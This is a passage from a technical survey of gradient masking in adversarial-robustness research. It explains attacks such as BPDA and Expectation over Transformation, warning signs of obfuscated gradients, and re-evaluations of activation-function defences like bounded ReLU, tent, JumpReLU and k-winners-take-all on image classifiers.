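The paper doesn't discuss saturated units, which don't clearly belong to one kind. In the example with 100 inputs, the true slope at a gain of 10 was about $10^{-21}$ and the computer returned zero. Numerical instability made that gradient wrong, so it counts as shattered. But when several saturated layers multiply their tiny derivatives, the true gradient vanishes too, even in a network with only three layers. The saturation penalty doesn't make masking inevitable, because training can also satisfy it by moving a unit's sum further from the midpoint, as in Fontana's version. Saturation is therefore closer to masking learned in training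 than to masking by design.

The classification is useful mainly because each kind of obfuscation has its own remedy.

### Replacing a derivative in the backward pass

The remedy for shattered gradients is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). It uses a surrogate gradient, the derivative of a smooth function that stands in for the troublesome layer:

1. Choose a smooth function that roughly matches the layer.
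2. Run the image forward through the real network and store the input to every layer.
3. Compute the gradient backwards as usual, but at the troublesome layer use the derivative of the smooth function.
4. Take a PGD step with this gradient and return to step 2.

The forward pass always uses the real network, so any image that changes the label there is a genuine adversarial example. Each step is slightly wrong, and the attack often needs more steps than usual.

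The simplest substitute is the identity function, whose derivative is 1. It suits defences that preprocess the image but leave it almost unchanged, such as JPEG compression. It would also work on Goodfellow's staircase, because the attacker would ignore the staircase in the backward pass and obtain the gradient of the undefended network behind it.

Thermometer encoding, one of the nine defences, was explicitly designed to break the linearity that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples. It turns each pixel into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, a brightness of 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. The code stays the same until the brightness passes the next level, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner replaced each step with a ramp in the backward pass.

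The original attack on thermometer encoding left 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031 per pixel. BPDA left 0% at that budget and 1% at half of it. When the network was also adversarially trained, BPDA lowered accuracy from 80% to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding gave 47%, so adding the encoding made the network less robust. The network had trained on examples from the weaker original attack, which did not protect it against BPDA.

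For a saturated sigmoid unit, the obvious substitute is the same sigmoid at a lower gain. In the example with 100 inputs, the forward pass would use $\sigma(10s)$ and the backward pass would use the derivative of $\sigma(s)$, which is 0.0066 at $s = 5$. All 100 gradient elements then have the right sign.

Brendel and Bethge lowered the gain in both the forward and backward passes, then tested the finished image on the original network. This worked on their networks, but using a substitute in both passes is often weaker than using it only in the backward pass. It failed completely against PixelDefend, another of the nine defences, and was many times less effective against thermometer encoding.

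A BPDA attack may fail only because the substitute was a poor choice. Raising the substitute's gain makes it more like the real unit but brings back the flat regions, where derivatives are small. If no good substitute exists, an attacker can estimate the slope from the network's outputs at many nearby points, as Tramèr and colleagues did against k-winners-take-all, a discontinuous activation function.

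### Averaging over randomness

If a defence applies a random transformation $t$ to the image $x$ before the classifier $f$, the attacker should aim at the average output over all transformations. The gradient of this average is the average of the gradients:

$$\nabla_x \, \mathbb{E}_t\, f(t(x)) = \mathbb{E}_t\, \nabla_x f(t(x)).$$

The resulting attack, Expectation over Transformation, draws several new random transformations at each step, computes the gradient for each, and moves the image along the average gradient. Averaging mostly cancels out any direction that helps against only one transformation, leaving a direction that works against most of them.

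Stochastic activation pruning switches off random units in every layer and is more likely to keep those with large outputs. Its designers had tested it with single-step attacks. By averaging ten gradients at each step, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9% at a budget of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031. They also had to fix the defence's division by numbers close to zero, which made the gradients explode.

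Another defence resized each image at random and padded it with zeros at random positions. Its designers had dismissed an attack over many random patterns as "computationally impossible", and their own strongest attack left the network with 32.8% accuracy. Averaging over the random patterns reduced accuracy to 0%, even when an attack counted as successful only if the network misclassified the image in all ten runs.

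Adding random noise to the image and averaging the gradients at the noisy points does not help an attacker against saturation. In the example with 100 inputs, practically all of these points lie on the same plateau, where the gradient is zero, so the average is zero too.

An attacker can get around vanishing and exploding gradients with a change of variables. Suppose a defence runs a long optimisation to replace each image with a similar one that a generative model could have produced. The attacker can search directly among the model's outputs. The defence should leave these unchanged, so the attacker doesn't need to differentiate through the optimisation.

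The table lists the seven defences with obfuscated gradients, each without any added adversarial training.

| Defence | Kind | What the attacker did | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | Replaced the derivative | 0% |
| Input transformations | Shattered | Replaced the derivative and averaged | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Shattered | Used high-confidence examples from the undefended classifier | 5% |
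| Stochastic activation pruning | Stochastic | Averaged | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | Averaged | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Vanishing | Replaced the derivative | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Vanishing | Replaced the derivative | 55% |

The rows are not directly comparable because the datasets and budgets differ. Local intrinsic dimensionality was proposed to detect adversarial examples, not as a defence. The two remaining papers used adversarial training, and the new attacks did not contradict their claims.

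### Warning signs

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* lists five signs that an attack is failing because of the gradients. A year later, Carlini and colleagues included similar tests in the checklist of *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*.

- A single-step attack does better than an iterative one. Many steps should achieve at least as much as one, so the iterative attack has probably got stuck.
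- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one. A white-box attacker can run every black-box attack as well, so knowing the gradient should never be a disadvantage.
- An attack with no size limit sometimes fails, although it could replace the image with any other.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks missed. Random changes are a very inefficient way to search, and a working gradient attack should have found these examples first.
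- A larger budget doesn't lower accuracy. Every image within the smaller budget is also within the larger one, and a significantly larger budget should add many adversarial examples.

Saturated networks would not show all five signs of masked gradients. If a gradient is exactly zero, an attack that follows it leaves the image unchanged after one step or a thousand, so comparing the two cannot show that the gradient is masked. Random sampling can also fail. In the example with 100 inputs, a test with 100,000 random samples would almost certainly miss the adversarial examples.

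The other three signs of masked gradients are more informative. Brendel and Bethge's networks had all-zero gradients on nearly every image, so a larger FGSM budget would hardly have lowered accuracy. Nayebi and Ganguli's unlimited attacks had already failed. A black-box attack would probably have beaten FGSM, because the stabilised attack was in effect a transfer attack from a low-gain copy of the network.

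### Attacks that use only the label

Carlini and colleagues also recommend at least one decision-based attack, because the label is the only output that saturation can't hold constant. Even if the scores stay exactly the same as the image changes, the label must still change at the decision boundary.

The Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues, described in the first section, moves a misclassified image along this boundary until it can hardly get any closer to the original. The attack adjusts the length of its random steps so that the image stays misclassified after about half of them. A smooth boundary is nearly flat at small scales, so about half of all short random steps from a point on it land on each side. If far fewer than half keep the image misclassified, the steps are too long for the local shape of the boundary.

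A similar search, using only labels, works on the unit with 100 inputs whatever the gain. The original image has a sum of 5, and suppose the attacker also has an image with a sum of −5. The attacker mixes the two in varying proportions, halving the interval each time, and after ten queries has located the boundary to within a thousandth of the path between them. Starting just past the boundary from the original image, the attacker then raises one input slightly. If the label switches back, that input has a positive weight. After 100 such queries, one per input, the attacker knows the sign of every weight, which is all that FGSM needs.

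Real networks have curved boundaries and thousands of inputs, so decision-based attacks need many more queries. They also search locally and may settle on a boundary point that isn't the nearest, so the distance they find is only an upper bound on the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation. If a defence is randomised, the predicted label of a single image can change from one query to the next, which misleads the search.

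### A loss that ignores the scale of the scores

Croce and Hein dealt with oversized logits by changing the loss. One of the two versions of PGD in AutoAttack maximises the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{j \ne y} z_j}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}.$$

Here $z_y$ is the logit of the correct class, and $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. The loss is negative while the network is right and positive once it is wrong.

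Multiplying every logit by a positive constant $k$ multiplies the DLR's numerator and denominator by $k$, so the ratio stays the same. This holds at every image, so the gradient with respect to the pixels doesn't change either. If the logits are 5, 3 and 1 and the first class is correct, the DLR is $-2/4 = -0.5$. If a defence multiplies these logits by 100, the DLR is $-200/400$, which is still −0.5. The same scaling reduces the probability of the second class from 0.12 to about $10^{-87}$, and the cross-entropy gradient becomes zero in single precision.

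The denominator uses the third-largest logit because, with the second-largest, the ratio would equal −1 for every correctly classified image, making the loss flat.

The DLR loss can't restore a gradient that rounds to zero in the hidden layers. Both versions of PGD in AutoAttack then fail, and so does the FAB attack, which also relies on gradients. That leaves only the Square Attack, which tries random square-shaped changes and checks how the model's scores change. On a plateau the scores barely change, so they do little to guide the search.

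### Rounding error in cross-entropy attacks

The previous section described how Yu and colleagues rescale the logits to limit rounding error in the cross-entropy gradient. The best lead for the top logit depends on how many rivals are close behind. If $m$ classes tie for second place, setting the derivative to zero in their analysis gives

$$t = 1 + m\,e^{-t},$$

which is 1.28 for one rival and about 2.1 for nine. The logits change as the attack proceeds, so the method recalculates the best lead before each step.

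They tested it with 100 steps of PGD on 30 published models, most of them adversarially trained. On 13 of the 15 CIFAR-10 models with a budget of 8/255, rescaling lowered accuracy by one to three percentage points compared with plain cross-entropy. The results were usually within half a point of those from AutoAttack, which takes at least 4,900 steps. The drop was much larger for a defence called neural level sets, which had 79.12% accuracy under plain cross-entropy and 40.12% after rescaling. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 39.77%.

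Rounding may not explain all of these gains, because rescaling the logits also changes how much each wrong class contributes to the gradient. That change can strengthen an attack even in exact arithmetic, and the comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

The method also overestimated the robustness of a model from MMA training, a variant of adversarial training. The model kept 47.05% accuracy under the rescaled attack but 39.76% under AutoAttack, so correcting the scale of the logits was not enough to fix whatever weakened the attack.

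### Zero gradients without a defence

In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) found the same failure in networks trained without a defence. They trained classifiers to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot, using greyscale images of 40 by 50 pixels. One training set contained only clearly blank or filled bubbles. The other also contained many artificial borderline marks.

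They ran 20 steps of PGD on 500 marked and 500 blank bubbles and checked whether the largest element of the gradient was exactly zero. With the easy training set, it was zero at the first step for all 1,000 images on a ResNet-20, a standard convolutional network. On a small three-layer network, it was zero for all 500 marked bubbles and none of the blank ones. A linear classifier had no zero gradients.

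Two similar images show where the gradient disappears. On one, the ResNet's logits were 49.2 and −48.6, which gives the wrong class a probability of about $3 \times 10^{-43}$. That is below the range that single precision holds at full accuracy, and both the computed probability and the gradient were zero. On the other image, the logits were 18.5 and −18.1. The wrong class had a probability of about $10^{-16}$, and the gradient was not zero.

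AutoAttack's DLR loss needs at least three classes, so Mahmood and colleagues kept only its numerator, the difference between the two logits, which never saturates. The table gives accuracy with each loss under APGD, AutoAttack's improved version of PGD. At 255/255, the attacker may change every pixel to any value.

| Network and training set | Cross-entropy, 32/255 | Logit difference, 32/255 | Cross-entropy, 255/255 | Logit difference, 255/255 |
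|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-layer, easy | 100% | 100% | 50.0% | 0% |
| Three-layer, with borderline marks | 49.8% | 0% | 50.0% | 0% |
| VGG-16, with borderline marks | 2.0% | 2.3% | 45.3% | 0% |
| ResNet-20, easy | 100% | 92.1% | 100% | 0% |
| ResNet-20, with borderline marks | 64.7% | 0% | 64.4% | 0% |

The cross-entropy columns contain two of the warning signs: unlimited attacks that fail, and a VGG-16 whose accuracy rises as the attack budget grows. But masking doesn't prove that a network is fragile. Both ResNets had masked gradients, and at 32/255 the corrected attack left one with 92.1% accuracy and the other with 0%. Clearly filled and clearly blank bubbles differ so much that a network trained only on them can keep its boundary far from both.

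Counting exact zeros is a quick check, but it misses gradients that are wrong without being zero.

### Automated screening

*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) presents a tool that checks for masked gradients before running any compute-intensive attacks. It combines three signals: the average length of the loss gradient at the test images, the gap between white-box and black-box results, and the sensitivity of the gradient to small amounts of noise. The tool reports masking when at least two signals exceed their thresholds.

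The detection method found masking in 11 of 12 setups known to have it. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from 64% to 100%. Talluri chose the threshold for gradient length on those same 12 setups and does not report a false alarm rate.

On ten published CIFAR-10 models, the gradient-length signal flagged the two with the lowest robust accuracy, and at least one of these was probably a false alarm. One was a ResNet-18 from fast adversarial training, which Yu and colleagues had also tested. Its accuracy was 45.75% under cross-entropy PGD and 43.21% under AutoAttack, a gap of 2.5 points, compared with 2.1 points for one of the models that passed. A long gradient means the loss is steep at the image, which is normal for a fragile network whether or not its gradients are masked.

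Saturation would have the opposite effect on this signal, because a network with all-zero gradients has an average gradient length of zero, the best possible score. A little noise would leave most gradients at zero, so the noise signal would probably stay low too. The only remaining signal would be the gap between white-box and black-box attacks, and one signal isn't enough to trigger a warning.

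The tool's quick estimate of robustness has a similar weakness. It compares the distance between classes in the last hidden layer with the spread within each class:

$$\mathrm{RDI} = \frac{d_{\text{between}} - d_{\text{within}}}{d_{\text{between}}},$$

with negative values set to zero. On the ten models, this score ranked robustness in much the same order as AutoAttack, with a rank correlation of 0.82, and took about a thirtieth of the time. But tight, widely separated clusters are exactly what Nayebi and Ganguli measured in their saturated networks, and a higher gain can produce them without moving the decision boundary. The tool would therefore probably rate such a network as highly robust.

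## 2017 to 2022: activation functions that clip, fall back or jump

Nayebi and Ganguli kept the standard activation functions and trained networks so that their units operated on the flat parts. Between 2017 and 2022, other researchers changed the functions, adding a ceiling, a slope back down to zero, or a sudden jump. This section covers six such defences. Independent groups re-tested two of them, the bounded ReLU and k-winners-take-all, and both failed. The tent function, JumpReLU, the steep-slope ReLU and high-temperature output activations seem not to have been independently re-tested, so the evidence for them comes from their designers' own attacks.

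### A ceiling on each unit

The bounded ReLU is a ReLU that stops rising at a cut-off $t$:

$$f_t(z) = \min(\max(z,0),\,t).$$

In *Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks*, Zantedeschi, Nicolae and Rawat (2017) proposed using the bounded ReLU, which caps its output at $t$, as a defence. They set $t = 1$ in their experiments. An ordinary ReLU passes on any increase in a positive input unchanged, so a small change to the image can grow from layer to layer. They expected the cap to stop this growth. The cap also gives the unit a second flat region, at high inputs, which corresponds to a dendrite far above threshold. The ReLU in Nayebi and Ganguli's networks lacked this region.

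They supported the idea with a comparison of two bounds. For an ordinary ReLU network $F$ with $L$ layers,

$$\|F(x) - F(x+\Delta x)\| \le M_1 M_2 \cdots M_L \,\|\Delta x\|,$$

where $M_j$ is the Lipschitz constant of layer $j$, the largest factor by which that layer can stretch a distance. For a network with bounded ReLUs they gave

$$\|F(x) - F(x+\Delta x)\| \le t\,\|\mathbf{1}\|,$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. This limit doesn't depend on the learned weights, and for a small enough $t$ it is the tighter of the two.

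It is easy to find a bound tighter than the product, because the product assumes that every layer stretches the perturbation by its maximum. That requires the worst direction of each layer to line up with the worst direction of the next. If five layers can each stretch a distance by a factor of 4, the product is 1,024. A change of 0.1 to every pixel of an MNIST digit has a Euclidean length of 2.8, so the bound would allow the output to move by almost 2,900.

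The limit for the bounded ReLU has a different defect. It is the same for every pair of images. If 100 units have outputs between 0 and 1, no two sets of outputs can be more than 10 apart. That is true of a digit and its adversarial version, but also of a 3 and a 7, so the limit can't rule out a change of label. Ordinary networks have a limit of this kind too, since the softmax probabilities for any two images are at most $\sqrt{2}$ apart. For small perturbations the slope matters more than the range, and between 0 and $t$ the bounded ReLU has a slope of 1, like the ReLU.

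In the original measurements on MNIST, under FGSM with a budget of 0.1, the bounded ReLU raised the accuracy of a plain convolutional network from 73.88% to 87.74%. But it lowered the accuracy of a residual network, which has connections that skip layers, from 61.88% to 58.51%.

The full defence also included training on ten noisy copies of each image, and the noise often worked better without the bounded ReLU. When Zantedeschi and colleagues transferred FGSM examples from another network to CIFAR-10 classifiers, the undefended network scored 51.55%, noise alone 59.96%, and noise with the bounded ReLU 55.65%. On MNIST, they measured an average loss gradient length of 0.0609 for the undefended network, 0.0244 with noise alone and 0.0753 with both. The larger gradient with the bounded ReLU is hard to reconcile with the claim that it makes a network more stable.

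Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, re-tested the defence a few months later. They could not obtain the code, so they reimplemented it from the description. They then ran their $L_2$ attack, which works on the logits, unmodified on the first 1,000 test images, with a randomly chosen wrong class as the target for each. The attack succeeded on every image. The table gives the average size of the changes it needed.

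| Network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 2.04 | 0.56 |
| Bounded ReLU | 2.14 | 0.58 |
| Noise in training | 2.66 | 0.66 |
| Bounded ReLU and noise | 2.58 | 0.67 |

The ceiling alone made an attacker's changes about 5% larger on MNIST and 4% larger on CIFAR-10. Adding it to the noise made almost no difference. Carlini and Wagner found adversarial changes no easier to see than on an undefended network, although Zantedeschi and colleagues had claimed that their defence would make them visible.

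An unmodified gradient attack succeeded on every image, so these networks evidently had usable gradients, unlike Brendel and Bethge's saturated networks. The difference is probably that a ceiling only gives the activation function a flat region, whereas Nayebi and Ganguli's penalty pushed units into that region.

### Falling back to zero

Rozsa and Boult (2019), in *Improved Adversarial Robustness by Reducing Open Space Risk via Tent Activations*, argued that a unit should stop responding altogether when its input is far from anything it met in training. Their tent function is

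$$f(z;\delta) = \max(0,\; \delta - |z|).$$

The function peaks at a height of $\delta$ when the input is zero, falls with a slope of 1 on both sides, and is zero beyond $\pm\delta$. Its shape resembles that of the radial basis function units that Goodfellow and colleagues tested in 2014, which also respond only near a centre.

The argument borrows the notion of open space from research on recognising unfamiliar inputs. Open space $O$ is everything further than a chosen distance from every training example. The open space risk of a unit compares its positive response there with its response over $S$, the smallest ball that contains the neighbourhoods of all training examples:

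$$R_O(f) = \frac{\int_O f(z)\,dz}{\int_S f(z)\,dz}.$$

A ReLU keeps rising as its input grows, so its integral over open space is infinite. A sigmoid's integral is also infinite, because its response levels off at 1 over an endless range. The tent has a total area of $\delta^2$, so its risk is finite.

This result concerns inputs of unlimited size, but pixels have a fixed range, which limits the input to every unit in a trained network. Rozsa and Boult acknowledge this and reply that the reduction is still large in practice. A more basic objection is that adversarial images lie very close to ordinary ones. Rozsa and Boult answer that such an image is far from the training examples of the class the network assigns it to, and so is in open space relative to that class. They also show that PGD widens the range of inputs to the top two layers more in a ReLU network than in a tent network.

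None of this shows how far an image is from the decision boundary. A narrow tent is more fragile than a ReLU in one respect, because with $\delta = 0.05$, the output of a unit at its peak drops to zero once its input moves by 0.05. Like a saturated sigmoid, the tent also passes back no gradient outside its narrow range.

Training sets each tent's width separately. Rozsa and Boult put a normalisation step before each tent to keep its inputs in a steady range, and they penalised wide tents. Averaged over six white-box attacks, their tent network's accuracy was 91.8% on MNIST and 73.5% on CIFAR-10, compared with 76.8% and 41.8% for PGD adversarial training.

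An attacker would use the best of the six attacks, so the average is a poor summary. The table gives the results of each attack on these networks, leaving out one that is almost identical to PGD. The budget was 0.3 on MNIST and 0.032 on CIFAR-10, except for DeepFool and the $L_2$ logit attack, which have no limit.

| Attack | MNIST, adversarial training | MNIST, tent | CIFAR-10, adversarial training | CIFAR-10, tent |
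|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.36% | 99.20% | 86.72% | 85.27% |
| FGSM | 96.13% | 87.56% | 64.95% | 83.62% |
| PGD | 91.46% | 88.37% | 51.56% | 84.63% |
| DeepFool | 2.09% | 92.92% | 9.78% | 83.41% |
| Logit attack, $L_2$ | 85.17% | 95.81% | 17.91% | 23.65% |
| Logit attack, $L_\infty$ | 94.58% | 97.77% | 54.91% | 81.23% |
| FGSM from an ordinary network | 97.86% | 73.90% | 85.03% | 82.48% |

The tent's advantage on MNIST comes entirely from DeepFool. Without that attack, the average is 91.8% for adversarial training and 91.6% for the tent. DeepFool repeatedly treats the network as linear and moves the image just past the nearest boundary. It has no limit on how far it can move the image, so its failure on 92.92% of the digits is a sign that the search went wrong.

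The table shows two more warning signs from the previous section. Single-step FGSM lowered the tent networks' accuracy more than 100-step PGD did, and FGSM examples made on an ordinary network lowered it more than those made with the tent network's own gradients. On MNIST, these transferred examples show that the tent network's true robust accuracy is at most 73.90%, well below the 91.46% that the adversarially trained network retained in its worst test with a budget.

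On CIFAR-10, PGD lowered the tent network's accuracy by less than one percentage point, much as FGSM did with two of Nayebi and Ganguli's networks. The effect of the width penalty also points to gradient masking. When Rozsa and Boult raised the penalty from 0.001 to 0.004, accuracy rose from 23.06% to 84.63% under PGD, but only from 74.15% to 82.48% on transferred FGSM examples. The smaller increase may still reflect a real gain in robustness. An obvious adaptive attack would use the narrow tents in the forward pass and wider ones in the backward pass.

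### A jump in a trained network

JumpReLU needs no training of its own. Erichson, Yao and Mahoney (2019), in *JumpReLU*, take a finished ReLU network and replace the activation function with

$$J(z) = \begin{cases} 0 & z \le \kappa\\ z & z > \kappa. \end{cases}$$

The jump activation function suppresses small positive signals, because they may come from an adversarial perturbation, and lets large ones through. The jump value $\kappa$ is chosen by checking how much accuracy the network loses on clean images. Setting $\kappa$ to zero gives the ordinary ReLU.

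The jump can also amplify perturbations that cross it. With a threshold of $\kappa = 0.07$, a unit with an input of 0.06 outputs zero. If an attacker raises the input to 0.08, the output rises from 0 to 0.08, four times the change in the input. Below the threshold the derivative is zero, so the attacker can't detect the jump from it.

Erichson and colleagues tested JumpReLU on CIFAR-10 against seven steps of PGD. On a wide residual network with FGSM adversarial training, it raised accuracy under attack from 60.43% to 67.89% and lowered clean accuracy from 93.72% to 93.01%. On the same type of network without adversarial training, it raised accuracy under attack only from 0.37% to 0.95%. They also reported that the bounded ReLU performed poorly in preliminary tests.

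Other figures suggest that their PGD attack was mild. It left an ordinary MNIST network with 66.69% accuracy, whereas PGD left Rozsa and Boult's with 0.39%. On CIFAR-10, the FGSM-trained network with plain ReLUs scored about ten points more than the 50.0% that Mądry and colleagues reported for a PGD-trained network under a seven-step attack.

The attacks that look for the smallest successful change are more informative, because Erichson and colleagues ran two of different strengths. They ran DeepFool for seven steps and a trust-region attack for 1,000. The trust-region attack controls how far it relies on its approximation of the network at each step. The table gives the average change each attack needed, as a percentage of the size of the image.

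| Wide residual network | DeepFool ($L_2$), ReLU | DeepFool ($L_2$), JumpReLU | Trust region, ReLU | Trust region, JumpReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.8% | 18.5% | 1.3% | 1.9% |
| Adversarial training | 7.5% | 43.8% | 4.8% | 6.1% |

JumpReLU made the ordinary network ten times harder to fool with DeepFool, but the increase was less than half with the stronger attack. Most of the first gain therefore reflects DeepFool's poor search. The remaining gain may be real, but both attacks follow gradients, and a better attack could reduce it further.

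Erichson and colleagues also found that adversarial examples computed at a low jump value fool networks with a higher one, but not the reverse. An attacker could therefore compute the gradient with the jump removed, much as Brendel and Bethge had computed it at a lower gain. In the main tests, however, seven-step PGD examples computed on the plain ReLU version were slightly weaker than the direct attack, leaving the adversarially trained network with 70.25% accuracy. As far as is known, nobody has tested the obvious combination, which keeps the jump in the forward pass and uses a plain ReLU in the backward pass.

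The paper presents the attacker's extra computation as part of the benefit, since PGD needs more steps to fool a network with JumpReLU. Each step took only slightly longer, though, with seven steps taking about five minutes instead of four. Another version draws $\kappa$ at random for every forward pass, expressly to obfuscate the gradients. Against this version of the adversarially trained network, the trust-region attack needed changes of 18.1% and succeeded on only 70.73% of images. The standard counterattack would be to average the gradient over many draws of $\kappa$.

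### Steeper slopes and saturated outputs

Borji (2020), in *Harnessing adversarial examples with a surprisingly simple defense*, also modified a trained network without retraining it. He multiplied every ReLU by a slope $\alpha$,

$$f(z) = \alpha\,\max(0,z),$$

with $\alpha = 1$ in training and values up to 100 at test time. An MNIST network with an accuracy of about 98% then lost nothing under FGSM at any budget he tried, for slopes of 10 and 100. A CIFAR-10 network with about 60% clean accuracy also did better under FGSM and PGD, sometimes at the expense of its accuracy on clean images.

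Borji suggested that the steeper slope might strengthen relevant features more than irrelevant ones, or that it might make the gradients explode. He thought the second explanation was perhaps more plausible, but found it strange that targeted attacks still worked.

Saturation of the softmax explains these results better than exploding gradients do. The networks have three ReLU layers in a row. Without bias terms, multiplying the slope of each ReLU by $\alpha$ would multiply every logit by $\alpha^3$, or a million at $\alpha = 100$. The decisions would stay the same but the gradient would round to zero, as with defensive distillation, and FGSM and PGD would leave the image unchanged. Real networks have bias terms, which matter less as the slope rises, so some decisions change. That fits the loss of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10.

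This account also predicts which attacks should still work. A saturated softmax doesn't block targeted attacks, and DeepFool compares class scores and normally doesn't use the softmax loss. In Borji's tests, the steeper slope made no difference to DeepFool or to an attack that takes one step towards the least likely class, and it gave only partial protection against targeted FGSM. In a wider test with 25 attacks, nearly all of the benefit was against a few of them, mainly FGSM and its variants, and one attack did much more damage than before.

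Borji then trained a second network to imitate the first and computed adversarial examples on the second network. These examples severely reduced the accuracy of the defended networks. The test is a transfer attack, because the examples are computed without using the defended network, although Borji describes it as a backward-pass approximation. He asked readers to treat his findings with scepticism, and this result supports that advice.

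A defence from 2022 uses high-temperature output activations with the stated aim of producing zero gradients. It changes the function that turns a network's final scores into its output. An attacker who knows the network can skip that function and compute the gradient from the scores, as Carlini and Wagner did with distilled networks in 2016.

### k-winners-take-all

A saturated unit gives an attacker no slope to follow. In *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019) instead tried to give the attacker a slope that becomes wrong after even the smallest step. They openly asked whether a network's adversarial examples could be "evasive rather than eliminated".

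Their activation function, k-WTA for short, acts on a whole layer at once. It keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the others to zero:

$$\phi_k(z)_j = \begin{cases} z_j & \text{if } z_j \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest entries of } z\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A layer with $N$ units has $k = \lfloor \gamma N \rfloor$ winners, where the sparsity ratio $\gamma$ is the same for all layers. In a convolutional layer, all positions and channels compete with each other.

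When five units have the values 2.1, 1.40, 1.38, 0.9 and −0.3, and $k = 2$, the first two keep their values and the other three output zero. A tiny change to the image that raises the third value from 1.38 to 1.41 makes the third unit replace the second. If a unit in the next layer has a weight of +1 on the second unit and −1 on the third, their joint contribution drops from 1.40 to −1.41. With ReLUs, it would have dropped from 0.02 to −0.01.

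In general, when unit $j$ replaces unit $i$ and both have the value $s$ at that moment, the input to the next layer jumps by

$$(W_j - W_i)\,s,$$

where $W_i$ and $W_j$ are the weights leading out of the two units. With fewer winners, the value needed to win is higher, so the jumps are larger. Between two jumps the network is an exactly linear function of the image. A ReLU network also consists of linear pieces, but they join at the edges, whereas those of a k-WTA network don't.

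A few jumps would not trouble an attacker much, so the defence depends on how densely they lie. Xiao and colleagues proved a theorem about a single layer with $N$ units, random Gaussian weights and no biases. Take an image $x$ with $m$ pixels. Multiplying the whole image by a positive number doesn't change which units win, so the theorem counts only the part of a perturbation perpendicular to $x$. Call its length $d$. If

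$$N \ge \Omega\!\left(\frac{m}{\gamma\beta}\,\log\frac{m}{\gamma\beta}\right),$$

then almost certainly every perturbation with $d^2/\|x\|^2 \ge \beta$ changes the set of winners. The symbol $\Omega$ means "at least a constant multiple of", and the probability of an exception shrinks roughly as $2^{-m}$.

The proof relies on many units in a wide layer having values just above or just below the threshold for winning. A perpendicular change to the image shifts each of these values by a random amount. With enough units near the threshold, at least one that was just above it almost certainly ends up with a lower value than one that was just below it.

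The theorem shows that a wider layer reacts to smaller changes. Halving the length of the perturbation divides $\beta$ by four, so the layer must be a little more than four times as wide. But the theorem applies to random weights before training, and its constant is unspecified, so it can't be used to calculate an actual width. It guarantees that the set of winners changes, but doesn't establish whether the network's decision also changes or how far away the nearest adversarial example is.

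The jumps don't make the network hard to train, and Xiao and colleagues proved a second theorem to explain why. In a wide enough layer, different training images have separate sets of winners, so training can adjust the weights for one image without affecting the others. In practice the sets overlap somewhat, but a change in the weights switches the winners for only a few images at a time, so the total loss over all the training images hardly jumps. For very small $\gamma$, Xiao and colleagues trained in stages, starting with more winners and gradually reducing the number.

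### Results and the claim about smooth approximations

The main tests used ResNet-18, a standard residual network, on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 0.031. The attacks were PGD, PGD with momentum, DeepFool, the logit attack and a transfer attack. The table gives the lowest accuracy under any of them, with $\gamma = 0.1$ for the k-WTA networks. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that explicitly balances clean accuracy against robustness, and free adversarial training is a variant that reduces the computation needed for training.

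| Training | ReLU, clean | ReLU, under attack | k-WTA, clean | k-WTA, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.9% | 0.0% | 89.3% | 13.1% |
| Adversarial | 83.5% | 43.6% | 78.9% | 50.7% |
| TRADES | 79.7% | 49.8% | 76.6% | 55.0% |
| Free adversarial | 82.6% | 41.6% | 78.4% | 49.1% |

k-WTA lowered clean accuracy by three to five percentage points and raised accuracy under attack by five to thirteen. On a dataset of photographed house numbers, the gain with adversarial training was 14 points.

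By 2019, researchers knew that an attacker could replace a function that has an unusable gradient with a smooth one in the backward pass. Xiao and colleagues argued that this would fail against k-WTA because they knew of no smooth function that approximates it. Even if one existed, they argued, the attacker would have to use it in every layer, and the accumulated errors would make the estimated gradient useless.

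They also checked whether black-box attacks did more damage than white-box attacks, a common warning sign that robustness is an artefact. They considered adversarial examples from an independently trained copy of the network the strongest black-box attack, and even these did less damage than the white-box attacks. They took this as evidence that the robustness was not an artefact.

Tramèr and colleagues disagreed that this was a strong test. Two networks with the same architecture can differ widely internally if they start from different random weights, and even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time. Such attacks therefore can't disprove a claim of robust accuracy below roughly 50%, and the claims for k-WTA on CIFAR-10 were mostly in that range. Tramèr and colleagues also criticised the direct attacks, which had only 20 to 40 steps and no restarts. DeepFool and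 the logit attack minimised $L_2$ distance, although the budget was in $L_\infty$. Most importantly, the tests included no attack that used only the network's scores or labels, without gradients.

### Averaging over the jumps

Tramèr and colleagues first ran ordinary PGD for 400 steps instead of 40. The loss fluctuated wildly with no steady trend, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. They then plotted the gap between the correct class's score and the highest score among the other classes, moving in a random direction from a clean image. The gap stayed roughly constant over a very short distance, jumped to a different value, and stayed there until the next jump, all within a 0.1% change to the input. The gradient was correct on each small plateau but didn't predict the gap beyond it.

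To fix this, they looked at the trend over the whole region the attacker may use. At each of its 100 steps, the attack made 20,000 noisy copies of the image, using random perturbations in pairs, $\delta$ and $-\delta$, with a standard deviation of 8/255, equal to the budget. It combined the measurements from all the copies into one direction and moved the image along it.

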